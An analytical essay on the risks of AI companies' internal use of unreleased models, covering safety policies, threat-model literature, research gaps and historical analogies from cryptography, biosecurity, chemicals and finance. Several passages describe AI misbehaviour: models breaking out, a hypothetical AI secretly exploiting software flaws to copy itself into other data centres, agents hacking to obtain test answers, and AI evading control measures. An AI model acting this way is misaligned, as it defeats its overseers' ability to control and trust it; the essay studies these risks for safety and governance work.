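The remedy is better timing, and Anthropic's 2023 policy gives an example. The company promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It designed the tests to give a warning while a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Because that margin was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model that passed one test should not become dangerous before the next. If a test gave the warning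 before the security for the next level was ready, the company had to stop training.

The arithmetic is sound if the tests can detect the ability in question and progress between tests is fairly smooth, but neither condition is certain. Anderljung and colleagues reported that some abilities had appeared quite suddenly as models grew, and Anthropic admitted that nobody could yet determine the true upper limit of what a model can do. Still, a company that followed this plan would have examined internal risks on a schedule, without waiting for an incident.

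### Why METR came to doubt the release check

On 80,000 Hours, Barnes explained that by the time a company tests a finished model, it has already made the most important decision, which was to build it. A thief can now steal the model, and an employee can misuse it. The company will also be reluctant to leave the model idle after spending so much on it (Wiblin put the cost of a leading model at around $100 million, perhaps more), and its researchers will be curious to try it on their own projects.

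Barnes would therefore put the main check before training. The company would estimate how far its best existing model was from abilities that would require stronger safeguards, work out which of those safeguards would be ready and when, and then decide how large a step to take. In Wiblin's example, a company that plans to use ten times as much computing power as before could first use about three times as much, test the result, and then decide whether to go on. Barnes thought companies might accept this, since several medium-sized runs also teach them how to use computing power efficiently. Asking a company to build an expensive model and then delete it is much less promising than this.

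The tests would also change. If customers are the only concern, a tester should examine the product with all its filters and refusals. But a thief could remove those safeguards, or improve the model with a little extra training on dangerous material. Barnes wanted tests to show the most a model could do after changes like these that take little effort.

Barnes then argued, in "a bit of a hot take", that testing before release could do harm if it delays the release. A company can fairly easily reverse a release by withdrawing the model from its servers, unless it has published the weights. While the model is available, outside experts can discover what it can do and warn against building a stronger one. If the company holds the model back, it may build the stronger one before anyone outside has seen the first. Barnes feared that the gap between what companies had and what anyone else had meaningfully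 overseen could become arbitrarily large.

The argument works best for a danger that outsiders would notice but the company would miss or prefer not to mention. It is much weaker for a model that is good at breaking into computers, since withdrawing the model doesn't undo the break-ins. Outsiders would also be testing the version with safeguards, which reveals little about the company's internal helpful-only model. And their warning would achieve nothing unless somebody acted on it before the next training run. Since Barnes spoke, OpenAI's agreement with the four evaluators has provided another way to narrow the gap, by giving outsiders access to the model without releasing it to the public. If such access becomes routine and thorough, there will be little reason to release a model early for oversight.

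### How company policies stand in 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development, so by that count the old imbalance had almost disappeared. The count slightly overstates the change, because a rule that stops a company from training a model further doesn't necessarily stop its staff from using the model they already have.

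The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has two levels of concern. A model at the High level needs safeguards against misuse before release, and until then needs only appropriate security. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August 2026, internal tests suggested that a forthcoming model called Astra might be Critical in its hacking abilities. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until it could meet stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

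OpenAI then began to rewrite the framework, much of which dates from 2023, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. The company said it was responding to both its models' growing abilities and the breach of Hugging Face. The two came within weeks of each other, so it's hard to tell whether OpenAI acted because the danger had grown or because the public had seen it. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, in addition to the safety review before internal use.

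Anthropic's current policy, from July 2026, requires a public risk report every three to six months. The report must cover an internal model if Anthropic judges that its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of earlier models. Any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research counts automatically. Between reports, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis, starting only when it makes such a judgement. Staff may therefore be using the model for some weeks before the public hears about its risks.

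The policy also covers risks from insiders. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. For the most capable systems, Anthropic recommends that every developer adopt controls strong enough to restrain even its own chief executive.

That last measure is a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow such recommendations on its own. In 2023 it had committed to pause whenever its safety measures fell behind its models, whatever its competitors did. It now addresses internal use in far more detail but makes less binding commitments. Its reason is that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Solving that problem would take a rule that applied to all developers at once. More information about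 internal models would not solve it, nor would independent funding for the people who study them.

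## Do the field's threat models follow what is publicly visible?

The shortage of public evidence about internal use suggests a broader criticism of the field, that its threat models simply follow what people can see. This claim is too vague to test as it stands. The public can see what AI systems can do, where people use them and what harm they cause, and following each of these would produce a different order of events.

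If threat models follow visible capabilities, we should expect researchers to describe a danger only after a public system has shown the ability it requires. If threat models follow visible settings, we should expect scenarios set where outsiders can watch AI at work. Researchers would turn to a hidden setting, one from which outsiders get no regular information, only after something leaks out of it. If threat models follow visible harms, serious study would begin after a public incident.

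### What the order of events shows

The claim about harms is the easiest to check, and for research on rogue models it is wrong. METR's essay, Apollo's report and California's law all came before the first known breakouts in May 2026. The evidence on theft is less clear. The alleged copying at Google began before RAND published its work on securing weights, but it couldn't have drawn attention until someone discovered it.

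The claim about harms fits companies better. In January 2025, METR asked developers to monitor internal activity, but OpenAI extended its monitoring to all tool use by its strongest models only after the Hugging Face breach. The models' growing abilities may also have been a reason for the change.

Researchers also described threats before the relevant capabilities were visible. Bostrom wrote about boxed machines in 2014, and before ChatGPT existed, Cotra imagined a company staffed by copies of its own model. But public systems did influence what kind of machine researchers imagined. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, summarises 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. One expert, Daniel Filan, recalled that many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program,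 because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. By the time of the interviews, seven of the experts expected the first human-level AI to be much like the language models of the day, and four expected something quite different.

Two of those seven thought the field should concentrate on language models regardless of how likely they were to reach human level, because researchers can study them and can't study an unknown successor. On this view, someone with a truck heading towards them should watch the truck, even if heart disease is more likely to kill them. That is a reasonable defence of focusing on what is easiest to see, but it leaves open when researchers should turn to other threats.

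The available systems also limited the work researchers could do. Evan Hubinger, another interviewee, defended the theoretical research of earlier years, saying that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. By the time of the interview, Hubinger thought the best work was all empirical. Visible capabilities therefore explain when experiments began much better than they explain when researchers thought of the danger.

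The dates are least helpful for judging whether the settings of threat models follow what is publicly visible. Apollo published a full report on internal deployment when almost nothing public showed what internal models could reach, which looks like a clear counterexample. But Apollo and METR both tested models for the companies that built them, and probably knew more about internal deployment than the public did. The claim could still hold if it is about what researchers themselves can see. Testing it properly requires looking at where researchers set their scenarios.

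### Ten threat models, sorted by setting

*Threat Model Literature Review* (Kenton, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, November 2022) surveys ten accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to existential catastrophe. It sorts the accounts by technical cause and by the path to catastrophe. The technical causes are specification gaming, in which a system exploits flaws in the feedback its designers give it, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but causes unwanted behaviour elsewhere. Catastrophe then comes about either through a system that seeks power or through the interaction of many systems.

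This scheme leaves out where the AI is when things go wrong and who is using it. The table sorts the same ten by where the main events happen, according to the review's summaries.

| Setting | Threat model | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Hubinger, Ngo | Training produces a model that hides its real aims |
| Internal use | Cotra | A company sets copies of its model to work on research |
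| Use across the economy | Christiano (two scenarios), Critch | Society comes to depend on many AI systems and loses control of them |
| Unstated | Carlsmith, Cohen and colleagues, Shah, Soares | A capable system seeks power or tampers with its rewards, whoever is using it |

Some of these placements are debatable. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) concerns "deployed" systems, but the user of a deployed system could be a customer or the developer. Carlsmith also says he is less interested than some other writers in AI that improves itself and in one actor coming to dominate the world, the scenarios in which a developer's private use of its own model matters most. Cohen and colleagues' argument applies wherever people train an advanced system with rewards, so it could go under training. Neither change would add anything to the row for internal use.

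The largest group of the ten scenarios leaves the setting open. Three take place in public view and one inside a company, which is a mild tilt towards the visible. These writers were therefore mostly indifferent to setting in 2022, and the criticism that they followed public attention doesn't fit them well.

Threat scenarios that didn't specify a setting caused a problem later, because they gave no reason to check a model at one stage of its lifecycle instead of another. The people who wrote rules in 2023 had to choose a stage for their tests, and most of the detailed duties applied at release.

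The review's entry on Cotra, its only scenario of internal use, shows that even careful reviewers can overlook a feature they have no category for. They praised the scenario for its clear assumptions and its detail about how a model could become deceptive. Under weaknesses they listed "unnecessary details", including the deployment of huge numbers of copies at once, which a company could do in stages instead. Neither list mentions that the company itself is the user.

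Yanai and Lercher (2020) describe a similar lapse in an experiment where they gave students made-up data on body mass and daily steps, which formed a picture of a gorilla when plotted. Students who had specific hypotheses to test were more likely to miss the gorilla.

The reviewers' framework included how somebody builds the AI, and they criticised Carlsmith for leaving that out. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the review, similarly defines a threat model in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* as a development model, which explains how we get powerful AI, combined with a risk model, which explains how that AI leads to catastrophe. A third part naming who uses the system and where would add one line, and would have exposed the gap in four of the ten.

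Later schemes still classified risks by cause. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, a critique from June 2023, called the review's classification inadequate because of how the review handled the technical causes. Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025) divide the risks of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. These categories can cover internal dangers, since theft by an employee is misuse and an agent's escape may be misalignment. But they don't prompt anyone to ask whether a company's staff work under the same safeguards as its customers.

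Two exceptions from 2022 described how an AI could be dangerous without being released. Carlsmith considered setting a high bar for safety before deployment, but objected that a system could still seek power during training. METR made a similar argument in 2025. In Shah's own threat model, an AI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Its best plan is to do what people want while secretly looking for unknown flaws in software, then break into other data centres and copy itself there. OpenAI's agents later did something similar, though only to get the answers to a test.

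The review covers only misaligned AI, so counting theft and misuse by staff as omissions would be unfair. It was meant to help choose alignment projects, and sorting by technical cause makes sense for that. But such a list causes problems when people use it to decide where in a company to look for risks.

### What researchers published

Scenarios show what worried people, but we need publications to see what they worked on. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model to narrow these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, assigned each paper to one of eight categories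 based on its title and abstract. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they credited each institution in proportion to its share of the authors.

They found that companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, which they call "pre-deployment" areas. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with a group of high-risk topics such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Counted by share of authorship, the companies produced 8 papers on misinformation and the universities 53.

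This seems at first to refute the claim about visible settings. Researchers who followed public attention would have studied chatbots in everyday use, and the complaint is that they did the opposite. The figures also fit poorly with the claim about visible harms. Character.AI faced lawsuits alleging that it had designed its bots to be addictive and that they had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, yet Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or on the risks of forming relationships with chatbots. Delay may partly explain this, because their sample ends only months after some of the lawsuits began.

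"Pre-deployment" has a special meaning in these figures, however. It refers to aligning and testing a model under laboratory conditions, and has little to do with how a company uses its models before releasing them. None of the eight categories covers that:

- *Post-deployment risks* are limited to products "as deployed in the marketplace", which excludes use by a developer's own staff.
- *Privacy and security* includes theft of model weights, together with attacks on chatbots and violations of users' privacy.
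- A paper on whether a company's coding agents might sabotage its research could go under *alignment*, *agentic safety*, *testing* or *policy*.

Like the 2022 review, the survey by Strauss and colleagues was careful but had nowhere to record internal use. Each paper could have only one category, so the published totals would look the same whether the sample contained no papers on internal use or fifty. The sample also left out METR, Apollo and RAND, which did much of the relevant work, and it ended a month before Apollo's report. The survey therefore can't show whether researchers neglected internal use.

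Their explanation for the neglect of public use is more useful here. The public can see that people use chatbots, and can see some of the resulting lawsuits, but the companies keep the logs, so outsiders have little evidence of how a product affects its users. Models are much easier to study, because anyone can put questions to them and score the answers. On this account, researchers studied the models and neglected how AI is used, both inside and outside companies.

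The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* provide another check, because the last question was whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. Nine of the 17 experts said it relied too much on abstract argument, eight thought it was too insular, and six criticised how it communicated. Three said it had underrated public outreach and policy. The listed mistakes don't include neglecting what happens inside AI companies. This is weak evidence, since the interviewers didn't ask about such neglect directly and the sample included no one from MIRI, an influential older research institute. The list also contains only what the experts considered important enough to raise.

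In their other answers, seven of the experts wanted regulation, and the most common proposal was mandatory safety testing before a company deploys a new model. The complaint about abstract argument was also popular, and a field that responds to it will move towards things it can measure, which in 2023 meant models that were already on sale.

Some of the experts had nevertheless raised the main elements of the later worry. Cotra, Hubinger and David Krueger all called the point at which AI can do AI research a "critical threshold", and a company would normally reach that point internally. Cotra also hoped for tests on current models that would predict danger from future ones early enough for the developer to tighten its security. Ryan Greenblatt wanted researchers to check whether AI systems could get round the measures meant to control them.

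### How a streetlight can mislead sensible people

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that people can search where the light is even when they reason perfectly well. In its model, several people choose among projects of unknown value, see the results of everyone's choices, and then choose again. A project does not become less valuable when many people pick it.

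One of their examples has five people and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15, so an unknown project is worth 3.6 on average. If nobody knows at the start what any project is worth, each person tries a different one in the first round, and all five move to the best one found in the second. The chance that at least one project is worth 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and each person earns about 14.6 on average over the two rounds.

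Now suppose everyone learns at the start that a particular project is worth 6. Anyone who tries an unknown project instead gives up an average of 2.4 in the first round (6 − 3.6) for a 20% chance of earning an extra 9 in the second, which is worth only 1.8. So everyone takes the known project twice and earns 12, and nobody finds a project worth 15. True information has left them all worse off, because anyone who explores takes the whole first-round loss, while everyone shares the discovery.

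The team tested this online in December 2024 with 180 participants, in groups of five. Each group searched five mountains, each of which hid a cheap, a middling or a valuable gem. In some rounds the experimenters revealed one gem beforehand. When it was a middling one:

- the share of unknown mountains that a group explored fell by 39 percentage points;
- the chance of finding a valuable gem, in rounds that had one, fell by 56 points;
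- the group's earnings fell by about 5%.

Revealing a low-value gem had no significant effect. Competition weakened the streetlight effect. When only three players could profit from the same mountain, revealing a middling gem reduced the chance of finding a valuable one by about 24 percentage points, though this estimate is quite uncertain. When only one player could profit, the effect disappeared.

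Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease between 1980 and 2019. In 1982 scientists linked Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, to a moderately promising gene. They focused on that gene over other candidates and identified the real cause only in 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, produced only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found its cause in 1991.

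Across the full sample, diseases with a middling lead by 2000 were 10.5 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than diseases with only weak leads, and a breakthrough took 1.7 years longer. The figure in the paper's abstract is 16 points, close to the result for diseases that few researchers studied. Where many researchers competed, the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

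Diseases with middling leads might simply be harder to solve. To account for this, the team used the fact that scientists tend to start with genes that humans share with mice, because they are convenient to study. Diseases in which more of these genes were middling leads had fewer breakthroughs. The estimated drop from this method is 60 points, which is probably too high because the comparison group includes diseases for which scientists already had a breakthrough.

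Parts of this fit AI safety well. Studying a released model is a good middling project, because a researcher can get a publishable result without anybody's permission. Someone who wants to study internal use may negotiate for months and have nothing to publish, and if they do publish, everyone else can learn from the results too. The experiment also suggests that public misuse could hold the field's attention because it was worth studying, and that a poor topic would not have distracted researchers for long.

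The comparison fails for a more basic reason, however. A geneticist can study any of about 19,000 genes, but an outside researcher needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The players also knew how many valuable gems to expect, whereas nobody knows how many AI settings have serious hidden problems. So the numbers don't apply to AI research, but the finding about competition might, since a small research group gains more from opening a neglected subject than from joining a crowded one. This could be one reason METR and Apollo began studying internal use when larger institutions had not.

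### Was it visibility, tractability or money?

Researchers may have neglected internal use because they couldn't see it. They may also have thought it wasn't tractable, meaning that a given amount of work would do little to reduce the problem. These explanations are hard to separate because a problem that is out of sight is usually also hard to work on. The most helpful cases are problems that were visible but seemed intractable, or hidden but seemed tractable.

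| | Outsiders could make progress | Outsiders could make little progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Public could see the problem** | Behaviour of released models: much research | Effects of chatbots on their users: little research |
| **Public could not see the problem** | Security of model weights: systematic study by 2024 | Staff use of unreleased models: little research before 2025 |

Of the two mixed cases, the one that was easier to study got more attention. The public could read about chatbots' effects on teenagers, but researchers had no logs and published very little. Nobody outside could inspect a company's defences against theft, but RAND could draw on ordinary security practice. Four hand-picked cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that researchers neglected internal use more because they had no way to study it than because it wasn't publicly visible.

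Tractability doesn't fully explain the late attention either. Apollo's legal review needed no access to any company, and a lawyer could have started one in 2023. Researchers could also have given a public model the tools and permissions of an employee at an imaginary AI company and watched what it did. This kind of work may have come late because the risks were out of public view, or because there were too few people to do it.

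Funding could have steered researchers as well. Cotra's team at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, put out one call for benchmarks of how well AI agents perform difficult real-world tasks, and another for studies and forecasts of language models' near-term abilities and effects. Such funding draws researchers towards systems they can test, usually those on sale. But a benchmark of public agents also gives a rough idea of what an internal agent could do, so the calls may have helped researchers understand both. Funders also read the same news as everyone else, so their calls may only have reflected what was already publicly visible.

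To test these explanations, researchers could re-sort Strauss and colleagues' set of papers by setting, adding papers from non-profit groups and from the years since March 2025. They could then compare the results with three sets of dates: when companies disclosed something about internal use, when they gave outsiders access, and when funders offered money for the subject. If visibility was the main cause, new projects should follow disclosures, even among groups with no new access or funding. If tractability was the main cause, the increase should come mostly from groups that had just gained access. If funding was the main cause, projects should follow the calls for proposals.

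The events of 2026 are a poor test. The disclosures, METR's assessment of internal agents and OpenAI's agreement with four evaluators all came within about ten months, so a rise in papers this year would fit every explanation. Applications that funders rejected in 2023 and 2024 would be more informative. If many proposed to study internal use, researchers had seen the problem but lacked money. If hardly any did, funding was not the main obstacle, and interviews with researchers who considered the subject and dropped it could show whether lack of access put them off.

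## What do other fields show about dangers that began out of public view?

We can't tell from one episode in one young industry which warning signs are worth watching for. Cryptography, laboratory security, chemicals and finance have longer histories, and in each, some insiders knew important things years before the public did. Enough of the record is now public to reconstruct who knew what and when.

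### Discoveries that cryptographers made twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Armed forces struggled to manage the many keys they needed, but experts assumed there was no other way. James Ellis worked for CESG, the branch of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that protected official communications. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that nobody had any incentive to look for something "so clearly impossible".

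A wartime report from Bell Telephone changed Ellis's mind. Its unknown author suggested that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line, drowning out the speaker for any eavesdropper, and then subtract it. The caller needed no key, because the recipient had made the noise and knew exactly what to remove.

In January 1970 Ellis wrote a proof that coded messages could work in a similar way, with the recipient taking part in the encoding. A colleague, Clifford Cocks, found a practical method in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product, which anyone can use to encode a message. Decoding the message requires the two primes, which are extremely hard to find from the product. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, later worked out a simple way for two people to agree on a secret number over an open line.

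Academics made the same discoveries independently and published them. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the general idea in June 1976 and Williamson's method that November. A slightly more flexible form of Cocks's method appeared in 1977 as the RSA algorithm. GCHQ kept its work secret until 1 December 1997, when it released Ellis's history. Ellis had died a few days earlier (Schneier, 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*).

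IBM kept a different kind of secret, a powerful attack on ciphers called differential cryptanalysis. In the early 1970s a bank asked the company to protect the messages between its cash machines and a central computer. The resulting cipher became an American national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), who helped design it, writes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that by 1974 the designers knew of the attack and had strengthened DES against it.

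The attacker encodes pairs of messages that differ in a known way, then studies how the coded versions differ. The unknown key affects both messages equally, so it cancels out. To defend against this, IBM chose the tables that DES uses to scramble data so that a given input difference would produce any particular output difference at most a quarter of the time. If the tables act independently, an attacker who has to predict the output differences of ten tables will succeed less than once in a million tries (0.25¹⁰).

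IBM consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, and withheld the reasons for its design because they would have revealed the attack. Academic researchers rediscovered the attack in July 1990, with Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. In the preface to a later book, Biham and Shamir write that Coppersmith told them, shortly before the book went to press, that IBM had already known about the attack.

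The table gives each discovery's lead time, which is how long it existed in secret before it appeared in public. It also gives the longer wait until outsiders learned of the earlier, secret discovery.

| Discovery | Written record or knowledge in secret | Published by outsiders | Lead time | Wait until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption in principle | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | 28 years |
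| Cocks's method (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | 24 years |
| Williamson's method (Diffie–Hellman) | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months | 21 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | July 1990 | about 16 years | about 20 years |

The three-month gap understates Williamson's lead, because he wrote the method down long after thinking of it. Even so, academics caught up with GCHQ in a few years by working on the problem independently, without a leak. They also found things that GCHQ had missed. Ellis concedes that the closed community had not anticipated a family of methods based on the knapsack problem, though these proved weak.

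Outsiders had very little evidence of the secret work on public-key cryptography. When the cryptographer Blaze (1997) shared the news in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, the message described Ellis's history as the most interesting paper Blaze had seen in a while, which suggests that even specialists had not expected it. Outsiders had much more evidence about DES. The government published the whole cipher without explaining it, after IBM and the NSA had greatly altered an earlier IBM design and cut the key from 128 bits to 56. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES)*, a reference article, reports that those changes caused controversy and some distrust. Anyone could see that the designers were withholding something, but it was much harder to tell what.

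### Trusted people and dangerous materials

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, nobody noticed that the material was missing, which also suggests an insider. In 1992, for example, a trusted longtime employee stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant.

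Bunn and Sagan argue that managers focus too much on outside attackers. Casinos and diamond mines assume that some employees will steal, but organisations that see their staff as a carefully screened elite are more likely to believe that disloyalty happens elsewhere. After death threats against Prime Minister Indira Gandhi in 1984, Indian officials added guards to protect her from an outside attack, but two of her own bodyguards assassinated her.

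Colleagues often see the first signs and don't report them. Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008, called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told some of them to look out if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported this, and it became public only after Mobley's arrest in Yemen in 2010. Outsiders rarely hear about smaller incidents. Nuclear operators routinely share reports of safety accidents with one another, but Bunn and Sagan found no comparable system for security incidents.

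The best-known biological case is harder to interpret. In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone, and it closed the case in February 2010. Ivins had died in 2008 and never stood trial.

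The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found the scientific case weaker than the department had stated. Spores in the letters shared several mutations with spores in a flask at the laboratory. This is consistent with the letters' spores having come from that flask, but the same mutations could have arisen separately elsewhere, which the FBI had not rigorously explored. Even if the flask was the original source, someone must have grown more spores from it before mailing them. The committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. It offered no view on Ivins's guilt and did not review the classified evidence, as the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) explains.

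If the Justice Department was right about Ivins, there were early warning signs. Investigators obtained psychiatric records that began in 1978, two years before the Army hired him, according to CBS News. On security clearance forms, he had put question marks beside questions about mental illness, and nobody followed up. The psychiatrist Ronald Schouten recounts in NTI's *Risky Business* that therapists' letters went unread because they were long and hard to decipher. A court-authorised panel later judged that disqualifying information had been "readily available in the medical record", Good Morning America reported.

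Such records look more alarming to someone who already believes the patient was a murderer. An article in The Hospitalist, *Use of Psychological Profile to Infer Ivins's Guilt Is Problematic*, objects to using them as evidence of the crime. The findings about the laboratory are more reliable because they don't depend on who posted the letters. Army auditors found that Fort Detrick's pathogens lacked the minimum protection that nuclear and chemical weapons received, according to PBS's *Secret reports with security spotty many had access to anthrax*. The Army had issued a regulation on hazardous biological materials 22 years earlier, but two of the base's three laboratories didn't know about it and the other ignored it as outdated.

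The deaths did not bring lasting attention to insiders. *Lessons not learned* (Culp, 2013) describes how expert panels decided after the attacks that microbiologists doing unclassified research needed no intrusive monitoring. When scientists later debated whether to publish studies of the H5N1 bird flu virus, they discussed what terrorists might do with the results and ignored the people who already had the virus in their laboratories. So people in a field can keep worrying about the same outsiders even after a famous public harm.

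### What the makers of PFAS knew

PFAS are synthetic chemicals that repel oil and water and hardly break down. Manufacturers have used them since the 1940s in products such as non-stick pans, fabric treatments and food packaging. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) compared the scientific literature with 39 internal documents dating from 1961 to 2006. A lawyer had obtained the documents by suing DuPont.

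In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology reported that materials used to make Teflon enlarged rats' livers at low doses, and advised handling them "with extreme care". A 1970 memo described one of the chemicals, then called C8 and now known as PFOA, as "highly toxic when inhaled". Around 1980 the company looked at eight pregnancies among exposed workers and found birth defects of the eyes or face in two of the babies. Eight pregnancies are far too few to prove a cause, but a rat study at 3M, which also made PFAS, linked C8 to changes in the eyes of fetuses.

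DuPont moved female employees away from the chemical C8 and presented this as a precaution. In 1981 it told staff it knew of no evidence that C8 had caused birth defects at the company. An earlier memo shared by both firms compared C8's toxicity to that of table salt.

The delay before the public found out depends on which harm is counted and how much evidence is required. Gaber and colleagues give at least 21 years for adverse health effects in general, more than 30 for birth defects, and 40 for the toxicity that the 1970 memo described. The 40 years run roughly to 2011, when a panel of scientists set up under a legal settlement began to establish harm to people. Academics had already published studies of liver damage in animals during the 1980s, and late in that decade some warned that PFOA might be a severe health risk. A regulator who acted on those warnings could therefore have started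 some 20 years before one who waited for proof of harm to people.

Some other evidence appeared in print, but not much. In 1973 researchers published an experiment in which fumes from an overheated Teflon pan killed quail and parakeets. In 1980 the medical director of 3M reported raised levels of fluorine compounds in workers' blood, but found no ill effects. Gaber and colleagues searched for research on PFAS toxicity between 1940 and 2002 and found 595 papers, only 66 of them published before 1980. They conclude that these companies influenced the science mainly by withholding unwelcome results, a "production of silence", whereas other industries had relied more on creating doubt.

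The danger became public after a landowner sued DuPont in 1998 for dumping more than 7,100 tons of contaminated sludge on the landowner's property and into the Ohio River. The court process forced DuPont to disclose internal documents. The US Environmental Protection Agency then pursued the company for failing to report what it knew, and DuPont agreed to pay $16.45 million, including money for environmental projects. At the time, DuPont was earning about $1 billion a year from the chemical.

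The thirty-nine documents came from a plaintiff's lawyer, so they are not a fair sample of the two companies' paperwork and probably overrepresent damaging material. They are still good evidence for dates, because a 1970 memo proves that somebody at DuPont had the information that year, but they can't show how seriously most managers took it.

### The part of finance that reporters found dull

In 2004 Gillian Tett, a *Financial Times* journalist trained as an anthropologist, imagined a Martian landing in the banking district of London, New York or Paris and mapping where the most activity was. She compared this imagined map with what newspapers covered. She found extensive coverage of share markets and almost none of debt and derivatives, although these were growing fast and earning the banks large profits. The derivatives included contracts that let banks pass on the risk that a borrower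 would not repay.

In *Silos and silences*, Tett (2010) argues that journalists covered credit markets less than share markets partly because banks were secretive. The banks restricted journalists' access, and traders dealt directly with one another, so outsiders lacked good figures. Tett gives equal weight to what editors considered a good story. Share markets supplied events, prices and colourful executives who would speak on the record, while credit markets changed gradually, involved difficult mathematics and employed people who avoided publicity.

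The news database Factiva collected 116 million articles between January 2000 and July 2007. Fewer than 200 of them, all in specialist publications, contained the abbreviation "SIV", for structured investment vehicle, the kind of fund where the financial crisis began that month. Other articles may have described these funds without using the abbreviation, so the count may slightly understate the coverage.

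Finance differs from the other cases because it's hard to say who knew first. Individual trading desks saw their own deals, but nobody saw all the deals together. A board member of UBS, a Swiss bank that lost heavily, said most of the board had never heard of its "super-senior" investments before the summer of 2007. The bank's risk staff had told the board that the investments were as safe as government bonds.

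People who looked hard enough could see signs of trouble. In January 2004 Britain's financial regulator warned that some risks might become concentrated because risk was now easier to pass on, according to *The credit derivatives divide*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net. By 2006 uneasy bankers were sending anonymous emails to Tett's team. The same year the International Monetary Fund praised the spreading of credit risk for making the financial system more resilient, but the losses of 2007 showed that the worries were justified.

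The evidence is not strong enough to support Tett's belief that the worst abuses would probably never have happened with more outsiders watching. Journalists at Tett's own newspaper were watching from 2005, and a regulator had spoken before that. Tett also lists loose money and poor regulation among the causes of the crisis, and publicity alone would not have fixed either.

### Signs that recur

An outsider to these fields could have noticed a gap between how much a subject mattered and how much anyone had written about it. Tett found this gap in finance by comparing activity with coverage. In chemistry, millions of people were using a product when there were only a few dozen papers on its toxicity. With DES, the government published a standard for the whole country but left out the reasons for it. None of these cases is a clear example of people in an active field suddenly ceasing to publish.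 GCHQ's staff had never published on public-key encryption, and little was in print about PFAS or credit from the start.

Exemptions are the easiest of these signs for an outsider to spot, because they are usually written down. Fort Detrick's pathogens were exempt from the protection given to other weapons materials, and derivatives traders did not have to report their deals to a third party. US law required chemical companies to report substantial risks, but in 1991 DuPont decided for itself that it had nothing to report. OpenAI's 2023 definition of deployment created a similar exemption by leaving out use by its own staff, and anyone could have read it.

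In every case where the danger came from inside an organisation, trust took the place of a check that somebody else could have made. The nuclear managers Bunn and Sagan describe trusted screened employees, the UBS board trusted its risk department, and a public water utility in West Virginia passed on DuPont's assurance that the company's own exposure limits protected people's health.

Reporters overlooked credit derivatives because the subject was dull. On a much smaller scale, the letters from Ivins's therapists escaped attention for the same reason. Dullness played no part in the cryptography cases, because secret codes fascinate people. The public took an interest in public-key encryption as soon as it heard of it.

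Another sign is conduct that doesn't match the official account. DuPont told women that C8 was safe at the levels they were exposed to, yet moved them away from it. Bankers who worked in a market their employers called safe wrote anonymously to a newspaper. Outsiders seldom see such conduct at the time, but the employees involved do, and some could recognise what it means.

### Harmless secrets and false alarms

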